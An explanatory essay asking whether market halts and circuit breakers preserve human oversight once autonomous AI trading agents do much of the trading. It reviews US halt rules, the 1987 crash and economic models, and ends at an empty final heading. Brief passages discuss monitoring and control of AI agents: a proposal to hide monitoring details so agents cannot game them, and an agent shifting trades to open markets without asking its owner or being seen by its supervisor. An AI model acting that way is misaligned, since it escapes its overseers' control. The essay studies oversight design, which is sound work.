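# Do Market Pauses Preserve Human Oversight When AI Agents Dominate Trading?

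## Market pauses, AI trading agents and human oversight

A market pause is a period when an exchange stops trading in one share or in all shares. Some pauses are scheduled, such as the weekend closures of most stock exchanges. Others happen under rules that stop trading when prices move too far in a short time. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide rule of this kind in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Exchanges and regulators have defended such rules ever since, partly by arguing that they give people time to check what has happened, reconsider their orders and intervene if necessary.

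That defence developed in markets where people were fairly closely involved in most decisions to buy or sell. Software now places most orders, and in 2026 several retail brokers began to let customers hand their trading to AI trading agents. An AI trading agent is a system, built on a language model or other learned model, that decides on trades and places them without anyone approving each one. Whether a pause would still preserve human oversight if such agents did most of the trading depends on what the pause stops and who can use the time.

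### Orders, prices and liquidity

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange keeps waiting orders in an order book, and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. The price on a screen is normally the price of the last trade.

Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and volatility is how much the price moves over a given time. Suppose buyers have placed orders for 300 shares at $99.99, 400 at $99.95 and 300 at $99.80. Selling 1,000 shares at once would fill all three orders and lower the price by 19 cents. If those buyers had withdrawn and the next ones were offering $95, the same sale would have lowered the price by about 5%. Liquidity and volatility affect each other, because when prices jump, the firms that normally keep orders waiting tend to withdraw them, so the next sale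 moves the price further.

Trading also brings a price into line with what people know about the company, a process economists call price discovery. A pause interrupts that process, and a reopening auction restarts it. The exchange collects orders while trading is stopped, finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and executes the matching orders at that price. Continuous trading then resumes.

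### Kinds of pause

The word "pause" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who starts them and how much they stop.

| Type | What starts it | What it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A set fall in a share index, automatically | All shares and share options | In the US, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |
| Single-stock pause | A sharp move in one share's price, automatically | That share | In the US, five minutes, with possible extensions |
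| Daily price limit | A set distance from the previous day's price, automatically | Trades beyond the limit; trades inside it continue | Until the price moves back or the day ends |
| Discretionary suspension | A decision by an exchange or regulator | Usually one share, very rarely the whole market | From minutes to days |
| Closure | The timetable, or an emergency order | The whole market | A night, a weekend, occasionally several days |
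| Kill switch | A firm, its broker or the exchange | One trader, firm or agent, while the market carries on | Until someone restores access |

Market-wide halts, single-stock pauses and price limits are all circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically stop or limit trading when a price or index moves by a set amount. Discretionary suspensions and emergency closures instead require someone to notice trouble and decide to act. In the United States, an exchange can halt trading in a share while the company prepares important news, and the national regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days.

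Price limits are the loosest kind of market pause. Mainland China's main boards keep most shares within 10% of the previous close, and a share that has hit its lower limit can still trade if someone will buy at that price or higher. In practice, buyers often stay away, and the limit then works much like a halt.

Unlike the other measures, a kill switch leaves the market open. It is also the only one that targets a particular source of trouble, so somebody has to know, or at least suspect, what that source is. Some firms automate that judgement too, with software that cuts off a trading system once its losses or order counts pass a limit.

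Scheduled closures have been shrinking. US exchanges began trading almost around the clock on weekdays on 6 December 2026, leaving the weekend as the only long break in an ordinary week.

### The current US rules

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls from the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from large trading firms at the SEC's request, lists the triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The 7% and 13% triggers each stop trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day, and only if the index reaches them between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. Eastern Time. The 20% trigger ends trading for the day whenever the index reaches it. A rise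 in the index does not trigger a market-wide halt. The rules were still a pilot in 2021, and the SEC has since made them permanent.

On 9 March 2020, the market opened at 9:30. At 9:34:13 the index's loss passed 7%, and trading stopped across every US stock exchange. Reopening auctions began 15 minutes later, at 9:49:13.

The "market-wide" halt covers only shares and share options. Futures on the index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a later date, trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange under that exchange's own rules. Since October 2020, as the MWCB Working Group reported, those futures have restarted ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before shares can. The earlier restart was meant to allow some price discovery before the reopening auctions. It also means that a closely watched price is moving again before traders have had the full fifteen minutes to think.

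The Limit Up-Limit Down rule prohibits trades in individual stocks outside a price band during the regular session. Exchanges set the band around a reference price, which is roughly the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

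If a large company's share has a reference price of $100, its band runs from $95 to $105. When selling pressure pushes the lowest offer down to $95, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue at $95 or above, and buyers have 15 seconds to take the offers at the limit. If they do, or if the sellers cancel, there is no pause. If the offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, then reopens trading with an auction. It can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are too far out of balance. The same process applies in reverse at $105.

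Because the reference price follows the market, the band catches sudden moves but can miss gradual ones. A share that falls 3% every five minutes could lose about 30% in an hour without touching its lower band. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, the previous day's close, so it does catch a slow fall, but only one broad enough to pull down the whole index.

### What oversight involves

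Human oversight here means people's ability to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and make the decision take effect in time. Each of these steps can fail on its own. A risk manager may see within seconds that a share is collapsing but need an hour to find out whether the cause is real news, a forged press release or her own firm's software. She may know the cause but lack the authority to switch anything off, or she may act after the orders have already traded.

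A pause mostly gives people time to understand what is happening and decide how to respond. The halt can also alert them to a problem, but only if someone is monitoring the market, and it helps them act only if they have a control that takes effect before trading resumes.

How useful a pause is also depends on who is using it. Traders and their firms are closest to the decisions. They can cancel orders, change a system's instructions or use a kill switch, but they see little beyond their own positions. This group now includes private customers who run trading agents from a phone app and have no risk department. Exchange staff see every order in their own market and can delay a reopening or cancel plainly erroneous trades, though they usually cannot tell why a given firm is selling. Securities regulators and central banks can suspend trading or lend money to the financial system. They have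 the broadest view but are the slowest to act, because their decisions require meetings and often another authority's agreement. Five minutes may well be enough for a trading desk to pull its orders, but a central bank could probably do little more in that time than start a telephone call.

People can oversee a trading system by approving each trade or by supervising the system as it trades. If a person must approve each trade, every order already waits for review, so a market halt adds little oversight. Supervisors instead set limits beforehand, watch the trading and intervene when something looks wrong. The system keeps sending orders while they do this, so a halt may be their only chance to catch up.

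Humans seem more likely to supervise AI trading agents than to approve each of their actions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that having a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance may have to replace it (Breeden, 2026). The options she listed as under study include market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

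### Trading algorithms and AI trading agents

Computer programs have dominated share trading for years. High-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, account for about half of US share volume by the usual estimates, and large investors use other programs to place their orders piece by piece. These older algorithms mostly follow rules that people wrote or fitted in advance. They respond to the same inputs in the same way, within thousandths or millionths of a second.

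An AI trading agent works from looser instructions than a conventional algorithm. Its owner might ask it to look for undervalued energy companies and keep losses small, and the agent reads news and price data, forms a view and picks the trade. Wang and Saxena (2026), two computer scientists at Texas A&M University, reviewed 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They write that these agents differ from conventional algorithms in their adaptability and their ability to take in context from ordinary language. Many recent designs divide the work among several agents that act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Each of these adds at least one call to a language model, so an AI trading agent can be far slower than the programs it trades against.

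The boundary between AI trading agents and older trading programs is not sharp. Many older systems contain learned components, and a learned model that chooses its own trades counts as an AI trading agent even if it never reads news. But the distinction matters for pauses, because circuit breakers developed alongside fast programs with fixed rules, while agents that interpret events may also interpret the halt itself.

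AI agents are also less predictable, individually and possibly as a group. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that in public contests with real money, most models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions. Those differences would seem to count against herding, where many traders make the same trade at about the same time. But Adoni also found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that connect customers' agents allow Claude, Anthropic's model, and agents that use the same model and news feed may well make the same mistake. Breeden worries that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress.

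### How far adoption has gone

The clearest figures on adoption come from Robinhood, a US broker for private investors. On 27 May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform and have them place share trades without approving each one (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, according to The Information. By 29 September more than 150,000 customers had done so, and Robinhood (2026) announced a version built into its app for people with no technical skill. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers and noted that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

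So the number of agent accounts roughly doubled in under three months, but still covered only about one customer in 200. Robinhood said on its 27 October earnings call that these accounts held more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to a Chinese translation published by the financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is an even smaller share, about one dollar in 1,600, and at most about $1,700 per account. Agent accounts' holdings would have to double nine or ten times to reach half of Robinhood's present assets.

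Assets are an imperfect guide to trading, since an agent that buys and sells all day can generate far more volume than its balance suggests. Robinhood's report that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day is also an imperfect guide, because the tools include sources of market data and portfolio information. Roberts described agents as "transacting" that often, but a use may be just a price lookup. The average across 150,000 accounts is about 200 uses per account per day, which seems much more likely to reflect agents looking up information than trading.

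The account numbers are also a ceiling because they include agents that need the customer's approval for each trade, which are not AI trading agents in the sense used here. The app version requires this approval by default, but the customer can switch it off at any time. Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature that lets an agent repeat standing instructions around the clock, including overnight "while you sleep". A customer who uses it overnight has given up approving trades and, while asleep, will notice little of what the agent does.

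Professional firms appear more cautious. In June Breeden judged that trading firms were, for now, mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. Trade reporting from November suggests the same pattern. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production, but there were few signs of it acting independently. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. These traders have a stake in that conclusion, but their view is consistent with Breeden's.

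None of these figures gives the agents' share of trading volume, which would be needed to support any claim that they dominate. The figures do suggest that AI trading agents do not yet dominate trading, and that evidence about how pauses would work if they did has to come from today's markets and from simulations.

### Minutes for people, minutes for agents

An agent that needs 240 seconds to reach a decision, a figure from simulation research on language-model traders, can complete one decision in a five-minute pause and three in a 15-minute halt if it starts when trading stops. The 15-second limit state that comes before a single-stock pause lasts only a sixteenth of the time the agent needs for one decision.

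An older algorithm that needs a millisecond per decision could in principle make 300,000 decisions in a five-minute pause. Because its rules are fixed, the extra time is of little use to the algorithm, but it helps the people supervising it. A slower AI agent that makes one considered decision in five minutes works at about the pace of a competent person, so it can use the pause much as its supervisor does, to read the news and revise its plan before the reopening auction. An agent that takes ten seconds per decision would benefit more, because it could make 30 decisions in a five-minute pause and 90 in a 15-minute one.

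An agent may also be halfway through a decision when the halt begins. It then finishes its reasoning using prices from before the halt and sends an order that is already out of date. Whether that order enters the reopening auction depends on how the broker and the exchange handle it, and on whether the agent checks that the market is open.

Supervising several agents also limits what a person can do during a pause, because the agents work in parallel and the person has to check them one at a time. Someone in charge of 20 agents has 15 seconds for each in a five-minute pause and 45 seconds for each in a 15-minute halt. That is enough time to switch an agent off, but probably not to find out why it was selling.

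## The case for pausing the market

The modern argument for market pauses comes from the crash of October 1987. Between the closes on Tuesday 13 October and Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31%. It fell 22.6% on the Monday alone. President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, 60 days to work out what had gone wrong.

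The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the October 1987 crash to "mechanical, price-insensitive selling". Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling index futures as share prices fall, and more as they fall further. On Monday 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other institutions expected more of this selling and sold first.

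Kodres points out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed. But the task force's diagnosis shaped its proposal for circuit breakers, which were meant for a market in which large sellers were following formulas. That makes its reasoning more relevant to AI trading agents than its age might suggest.

### What the Brady report hoped for

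The task force expected a halt to help with payments by giving everyone time to settle up and check who was still solvent. Futures traders put up margin, a deposit against losses, and must add to it when their positions lose value. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, collect the money and pass it on. On Tuesday 20 October some clearing houses paid late, rumours spread about which firms might fail, and lenders became reluctant to lend until the Federal Reserve stepped in.

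A pause would also help the market find a sensible price. People could evaluate the news and calm down, and exchanges could publish the order imbalance, the amount by which sell orders exceed buy orders. The task force thought publishing the imbalance would attract "value traders", investors who buy when a share falls below what they think it is worth.

The remaining benefit would come before any crash. Portfolio insurers had assumed they could sell enormous amounts quickly, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity". If everyone knew that heavy selling would stop the market, fewer institutions would adopt strategies that depended on such selling. This works only if traders know the rule in advance, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything useful during a halt.

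The first plan for pausing the market, which the New York and Chicago exchanges proposed in July 1988, would have stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and two hours if it fell 400 (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Investors were to use the time to calculate their next moves. Today's halt lasts 15 minutes, a quarter of the shorter pause in that plan.

The task force accepted that halts could trap investors who wanted to sell and disrupt hedging, which is trading to offset a risk. It replied that the market had stopped in places anyway, so a planned halt seemed better than an accidental one. The New York Stock Exchange's order system had clogged, telephone lines had jammed, exchanges had improvised halts in individual shares, and some market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had been hard to reach. A planned halt also had to cover shares, futures and options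 together, because the clogged order system had cut futures off from traders who would otherwise have bought them, and falling futures prices then pulled share prices down.

As Kodres describes the original idea, a halt was meant only to keep prices from overshooting, not to reverse a decline, and trading might well resume at lower prices.

### Why buyers stay away

Two economists on the task force's staff, Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, later built formal models of the problem of finding buyers. Their 1991 paper, *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argues that ordinary orders make people commit themselves before they have the information they need.

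A market order trades at whatever price is available when it arrives. Suppose a share is worth $100, and the price falls by $1 for every 10,000 shares sold that buyers don't absorb. After a sale of 10,000 shares, buyers might want anywhere from zero to 12,500, so the price would end up between $99 and $100.25. Most buyers can accept that range. After a sale of 200,000 shares, buyers might want anywhere from zero to 250,000, and the range widens to between $80 and $105. A buyer who sends a market order then might get a bargain or overpay by up to $5, and can't tell which.

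A limit order caps the price a buyer pays but doesn't adjust to what happens after the buyer sends it. An order to buy at $90 won't fill if the price recovers to $95, even though the buyer would have paid that. It will fill if the price is falling to $70 on bad news the buyer hasn't heard.

Ideally, buyers could adjust their orders in response to everything that other people's orders revealed, until supply matched demand at a single price. Economists call this a Walrasian outcome. Market orders and limit orders both fall short of it, and Greenwald and Stein find that the shortfall is large when the wave of trading is large. Uncertain buyers order less or wait, so fewer of the shares for sale find buyers and the price falls further than the company's prospects justify.

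A halt lets buyers learn more about a trade before they commit to it. In the example, the exchange could announce that sellers were offering 200,000 more shares than buyers wanted and publish a likely reopening price. Some buyers would respond, the exchange would update both figures, and more buyers would come in. By the reopening auction, buyers would have a much better idea of the price, and they could still cancel their orders if they disliked it.

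Some early evidence for this comes from a small stock market that disclosed order imbalances for an hour before its auctions. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that halts there during the 1987 crash reduced the next day's opening imbalance and the initial loss. The halts had no effect on the long-run price response, which is consistent with the modest aim of preventing an overshoot.

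Kodres, who co-wrote a 1994 paper on when price limits can help, says halts are harmful in most theoretical models that compare them with uninterrupted trading. Halts do better in models where some traders know more than others, as they do in real markets.

Greenwald and Stein's argument doesn't require the buyer to be human, either. An order imbalance is a number, so an AI trading agent can read it as easily as a person can. But the agent may not have permission to spend a lot of money on a falling share, and getting that permission could take longer than five minutes.

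### When a halt stops a run

The problem is partly a lack of buyers and partly people selling without needing to. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, treat a crash as something like a run on a bank. Depositors rush to withdraw because they expect others to do so and the bank can't pay everyone at once. In a share market, the limited resource is market makers' willingness to hold more shares. The more they have already bought, the less they will pay for the next batch.

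Investors in the model know that a liquidity shock may be coming, in which they would all urgently need cash at the same time. Anyone who waits for it may have to sell after others have pushed the price down, so some investors sell early. Their sales lower the price that the rest can expect, which gives the rest a reason to sell early too.

An earlier version of the model, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012), is simple enough to illustrate with a share worth $100 on average and a market maker who would pay $90 a share if every holder sold at once. There are two rounds of trading, and the shock may arrive before the second. If the chance of a shock is one in four, a third of the holders sell in the first round, at about $96.67. If the chance is one in two, all of them sell in the first round, at $90. Half the time no shock follows, so they have given up $10 a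 share unnecessarily.

With a circuit breaker, the exchange stops a round of trading if the price would fall by more than $8. The rush to sell would lower the price by $10, so the exchange halts the first round and nobody sells. By the second round, everyone knows whether the shock has come. Holders keep their shares if it hasn't and sell at $90 if it has. The rule allows that sale because the exchange measures the new fall from $92, the limit reached in the first round. With a one-in-two chance of a shock, holders end up with $95 a share on average instead of $90.

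The same $8 limit does harm if the chance of a shock is only 5%. About 5% of holders would sell early without a circuit breaker, but half do with one, because anyone who waits might be unable to sell when the shock comes. That fear is extreme in the model, which treats a share as worthless to an owner who can't sell it in an emergency. But the result is a clear case of the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to trade because they expect a halt.

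In the 2024 version, a shock can also hit in the first round, so some early sellers need the money and the exchange can't tell which. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that the limit should be loose when a shock has probably already arrived, since a halt would block sales that people need to make. It should be tight when a later shock is moderately likely. If a later shock is possible but improbable, a tight limit encourages early selling, partly because it caps how far the price can fall, making early sales less costly. They propose a circuit breaker whose limit changes with these probabilities, unlike the US market-wide triggers, which stay the same in all conditions.

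### From steadier prices to human oversight

These models are about prices and losses. To get from there to human oversight, a defender of pauses needs four premises:

1. The trigger fires before most of the harm is done.
2. People learn something during the pause that bears on what to do next.
3. Someone has the authority to act on it, and a control that works before trading resumes.
4. The agents do not simply resume the same trades when the market reopens.

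If all four hold, people can use a pause to correct trading that was too fast to correct while it was happening. Automation arguably makes that chance more valuable. In an interview with the financial-law magazine IFLR, the finance professor James Angel said that in fully automated markets nobody is checking whether a price makes sense. If someone enters an order to sell a share for a penny, it may trade at a penny. During a pause, someone can check the price and act on what they find before the next trade.

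The models partly support the premise about timing, since a halt can come early enough to prevent a run if someone has set the limit well for the conditions. But the models cover only falls in price. An AI agent that gradually loses its owner's savings through bad trades, without moving any share's price much, will never trigger a circuit breaker.

The models also support the idea that traders learn during a pause, though what they learn is limited. Greenwald and Stein's buyers find out the size of the imbalance. The investors in the run model find out whether they need cash just by waiting. None of them has to work out why a system is selling, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

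Experiments suggest that whether a halt helps depends heavily on the quality of the information traders have. Magnani and Munro (2020), in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, set up a laboratory market where people feared a liquidity shock and received news over time about whether it was real. Halts could make participants better off when the news was informative, but had perverse effects on their trading when it was poor. An earlier experiment, *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2002), found that halts served no useful function. If these results carry over to supervising AI agents, a five-minute pause could help supervisors who have a clear record of an agent's reasons, but might do more harm than good if they have to guess.

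Everyone in the models decides about their own shares, so the models don't cover one person's authority to supervise another. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms did address authority, at the level of the whole market. It wanted a single agency to coordinate halts across shares, futures and options, and suggested the Federal Reserve. It also wanted records of the customer behind each trade, because the stock exchanges' systems showed only the broker. With AI agents, an investigator would probably need to know whose agent placed an order and which model it used.

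The run model assumes that investors are rational, so those who turn out not to need cash stop selling rather than resume the same trades after a halt. In Greenwald and Stein's account, sellers can return with exactly the same orders, and the price can still recover if enough buyers have arrived. A halt could therefore steady a market without preserving human oversight, since one group of AI agents could buy what another was selling with no person intervening.

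### Pauses for economies of AI agents

Some writers on AI safety want to extend circuit breakers beyond share markets to economies where AI agents buy services from one another. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that AI that can do everything people routinely do may first emerge from a network of narrower agents that combine their skills. It proposes keeping such networks inside controlled markets with several layers of safeguards.

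The proposed circuit breakers would respond to more than prices. A sudden rise in transactions between agents could trigger one, as could a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources or a jump in how fast agents create new tools. The lowest tier of response would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents could act, and the highest would pause all non-essential activity.

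The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues differs most from an exchange's halt in how the pause ends. After a 15-minute halt, US trading can resume whether or not anyone understands what happened. Under the proposal, a halt automatically escalates the problem for analysis, and full activity resumes only once the problem has been classified and, if necessary, contained. This gives overseers a chance to stop the same behaviour from starting again.

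It is less clear that people would do the analysis. The proposal includes certified human overseers with the power to intervene, but it would also let automated systems stop agents faster than any person could. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that there could be too much activity for people to check. Stopping one agent may not be enough, since it may have passed parts of its work to other agents. Overseers would have to track and stop those tasks too, and they would need a safe way to restart everything after a false alarm.

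A stock exchange would struggle to copy some of this. A halt with no fixed end could trap people who need cash, and the run model shows how fear of being trapped can set off early selling. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of monitoring to keep agents from gaming it. But US exchanges publish their triggers, and the Brady report suggests that halts may discourage reckless strategies, which requires traders to know that a halt will come.

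Still, there is good reason to put some controls at the market level. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, distinguish systems by who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can act on all of them. When several organisations put agents into a shared environment, each can act only on its own agents, and failures can arise between agents that no single organisation can control. A stock exchange is much like that shared environment. A broker can switch off its own customers' agents, but only the exchange or a regulator can stop everyone's at once.

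Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its action could slow this down. For example, a broker might hold every order for a minute so that a supervisor could cancel it. The delay needs no trigger, so it could catch the agent that is quietly losing its owner's savings. But a person supervising 20 agents that each place one order a minute would have three seconds to judge each order, and every order she let through would be a minute out of date. A halt at least stops trading in the share while she looks.

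## The case that pauses backfire

If shares are falling because of bad news, the price eventually has to reach a new level. Eugene Fama, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, objected soon after the 1987 crash that a halt postpones this volatility without reducing it. Suppose the news justifies a fall in an index from 5,000 to 4,500. The index drops to 4,650, trading stops for 15 minutes, and then the index falls the other 150 points. During the halt, few people believe the last price on the screen. Moser (1990) added that other markets rely on share prices, for example to calculate gains and losses on futures, so a halt in shares cuts off information they need.

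Kodres reports much the same from later theory, in which halts often delay price moves and volatility. In *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review for the UK Government Office for Science, the economist Lucy Ackert wrote that if a fall is a correction, a halt "simply postpones the inevitable". She thought a halt was prudent if traders were following one another on false information. But an automatic halt starts before anyone knows which kind of fall it is.

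Fama's objection weakens the case for steadier prices more than the case for human oversight. A supervisor whose AI agent is selling by mistake wants a delay, even if the price ends up the same. But the delay has to come before most of the harm, and a second objection is that halts make some of the harm happen sooner.

### Selling before the halt

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models traders who know that a halt may be coming. Some trade earlier than they otherwise would because they may not be able to trade later. Their early trades make prices more variable and can exaggerate the move that the halt was meant to contain. This is the magnet effect, which also appeared in the run model when a later shock was unlikely.

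An invented example shows how a fairly calm person could sell early. An index closed yesterday at 100, and trading will stop if it falls to 93. A holder can sell now at 93.2. If she waits, she expects to get 93.5 without a halt and 91 with one. When the chance of a halt is 5%, waiting is worth nearly 93.4 on average, so she waits. At 12%, waiting is worth 93.2, the same as selling now, and at any higher chance she does better by selling.

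Each such sale raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. It also lowers the price the next seller can get, which discourages further selling. If the next holder can get only 93.1, selling makes sense only when the chance of a halt is above 16%. So each sale makes the next more likely if a drop of 0.1 raises the chance of a halt by more than four percentage points. That seems unlikely when the index is at 97, but quite plausible at 93.2.

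Market makers buy shares hoping to resell them almost at once for slightly more, and a halt could leave them holding the shares while bad news arrives. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes how this risk leads market makers to offer lower prices as the market nears the level that triggers a halt. Those lower offers are closer to that level, so the price can drift towards a halt even if nobody is in a hurry to sell.

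Halts lead some traders to move to other markets. Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a large, liquid market and a smaller one linked to it. Traders move from the large market to the small one, and volatility and liquidity fall in the large market and rise in the small one. If the other market stays open during the halt, the reason to move is simpler, and Kodres thinks halting one market will inevitably send people to another. An AI agent with accounts in several markets could make that move without asking anyone, and a supervisor watching only the halted market would miss it.

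### How a halt can turn a buyer into a seller

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives a magnet effect from ordinary borrowing rather than panic. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a single trading day with two investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and neither changes the other's mind. The optimist is right and starts with 90% of the wealth. The pessimist values shares about 2% lower at the start of the day. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to hold more shares than he could afford with his own money. If the price falls 5% from its opening level, the share market closes for the rest of the day.

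While the market is open, the optimist can manage his debt by selling some shares whenever the price drops. Once it closes he can't, and a large enough fall would leave him owing more than he has. So he refuses to hold any shares bought with borrowed money through the closure. Only the pessimist can take them, and the price has to fall until he is willing to put all his money into shares.

Suppose the optimist has nine-tenths of the money and thinks a share is worth $100, while the pessimist has the other tenth and thinks it is worth $98. In normal trading the price is an average of the two values weighted by wealth, about $99.80. When the market is about to close, the pessimist's value sets the price, so it falls to $98. The effect is strongest when pessimists are fairly poor, because their views hardly affect the price in normal trading and it has further to fall when they set it.

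The prospect of a closure changes trading well before the market closes. In a market without circuit breakers, the optimist buys more as the price falls, because shares look cheaper to him and the pessimist, who has been betting on a fall, has more money to lend. With a circuit breaker, he buys at first but starts to sell as the trigger gets close. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing expected dividends and by moving the price towards the pessimist's valuation.

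A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the trigger reaches 6%, against a peak of about 3.2% without a circuit breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because the two investors have less of the day left to disagree about. The higher volatility makes the price more likely to hit the trigger within the next ten or 30 minutes than it would be to reach the same level without halts. The difference is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and grows as it gets closer, then shrinks again when the price is so close that it will almost certainly reach that level either way. Regulators who choose a limit using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often it stops the market.

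Greenwald and Stein argue that halts work by giving investors who think a share is cheap time to respond. But in the model by Chen and colleagues, these investors sell because a halt is near, which complicates the argument that a pause brings in buyers.

But the model leaves out most of what a halt could do. Its investors have nothing to learn from each other or from incoming orders, so a pause can't help them work out what shares are worth. Chen and colleagues describe it as a baseline to which others can add problems such as unequal information. A halt in the model also lasts for the rest of the day, as it does in the US after a 20% fall. A 15-minute halt gives a borrower much less to fear, so the effect is probably weaker. The effect can reverse if the optimist is rich enough to own the whole share market without borrowing, but that requires a large supply of safe bonds relative to shares.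 In the paper's 2017 version, the ratio of bonds to shares was about 0.17 for US corporate bonds in 2016, after allowing for defaults.

### When a halt leaves people better off

More volatility does not always leave traders worse off. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit breaker can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on why people trade. Some trade to share risk, as when a pension fund sells shares to someone better able to bear a loss, and a halt prevents those trades. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so a halt protects them from their own mistakes. In the 2017 version, the pessimist likewise keeps more of his money on average if the market closes early.

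In a variant where the second investor overreacts to recent news, the circuit breaker makes a gap of more than 6% between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, though gaps of 4.5% to 6% become more likely. Fewer extreme days could also benefit borrowers by reducing forced sales to meet margin calls.

For AI agents, this gives a defence of halts that doesn't depend on human oversight. If most agents trade too much and lose money, as most models did in the contests Adoni reports, a 15-minute halt might save their owners money. The saving would be small, though, because market-wide halts are rare and an agent could place the same bad trade after the market reopens.

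### What the tests have found

To test the theory, Chen and his co-authors used trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they measured the market's distance from the nearest trigger, which meant they didn't have to rely on the few days when a halt occurred. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became unusually heavy and further falls became more likely, all of which fits the model.

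The same pattern would also fit a market with no circuit breaker. When an index is already down 6%, there has usually been terrible news that day, which itself makes prices jump and people trade. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare that day with the same day without the rule, which nobody can observe. Sifat and Mohamad consider this missing comparison one of the main weaknesses of research on the magnet effect.

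They list 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. The evidence is stronger for shares than for futures, and many of the share studies come from Asian markets with daily price limits, where a share can get stuck at its limit for the rest of the day. They list *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, by Wong, Kong and Li, as finding the effect in China's market-wide halts of January 2016, but they list another study of the same halts as finding none. A few studies found that prices slowed or reversed near the limit.

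Researchers can run laboratory markets with and without a halt, which provides the comparison that real markets lack. In a 2001 experiment that Ackert describes in her review for the Government Office for Science, people hurried their trades as a halt approached, but prices strayed no further from the asset's value than they did without a halt. People did not rush in the later experiment in which halts served no useful function.

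The pattern in March 2020 doesn't quite match the theory either. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues examined nine market-wide halts in six countries and found that price moves accelerated as prices neared the trigger and that traders behaved more alike. But trading volume fell in most cases, while the model by Chen, Petukhov and their co-authors predicts that it rises. Falling volume looks more like buyers and market makers withdrawing than sellers rushing to get out.

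Probably the most relevant study for automated markets, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), found no magnet effect in 3,271 short interruptions in single shares on two European exchanges. Trading, aggressive orders and volatility gradually eased as prices approached the limit, and falling prices even recovered a little. This held at different levels of high-frequency trading and whether or not the exchange published the limit, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people rush towards a trigger when they know where it is. Still, these pauses were short and covered one share at a time, so a trader had less reason to fear one than a halt of the whole market. Hautsch and Horvath reached the opposite conclusion for US shares.

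### If the sellers are AI agents

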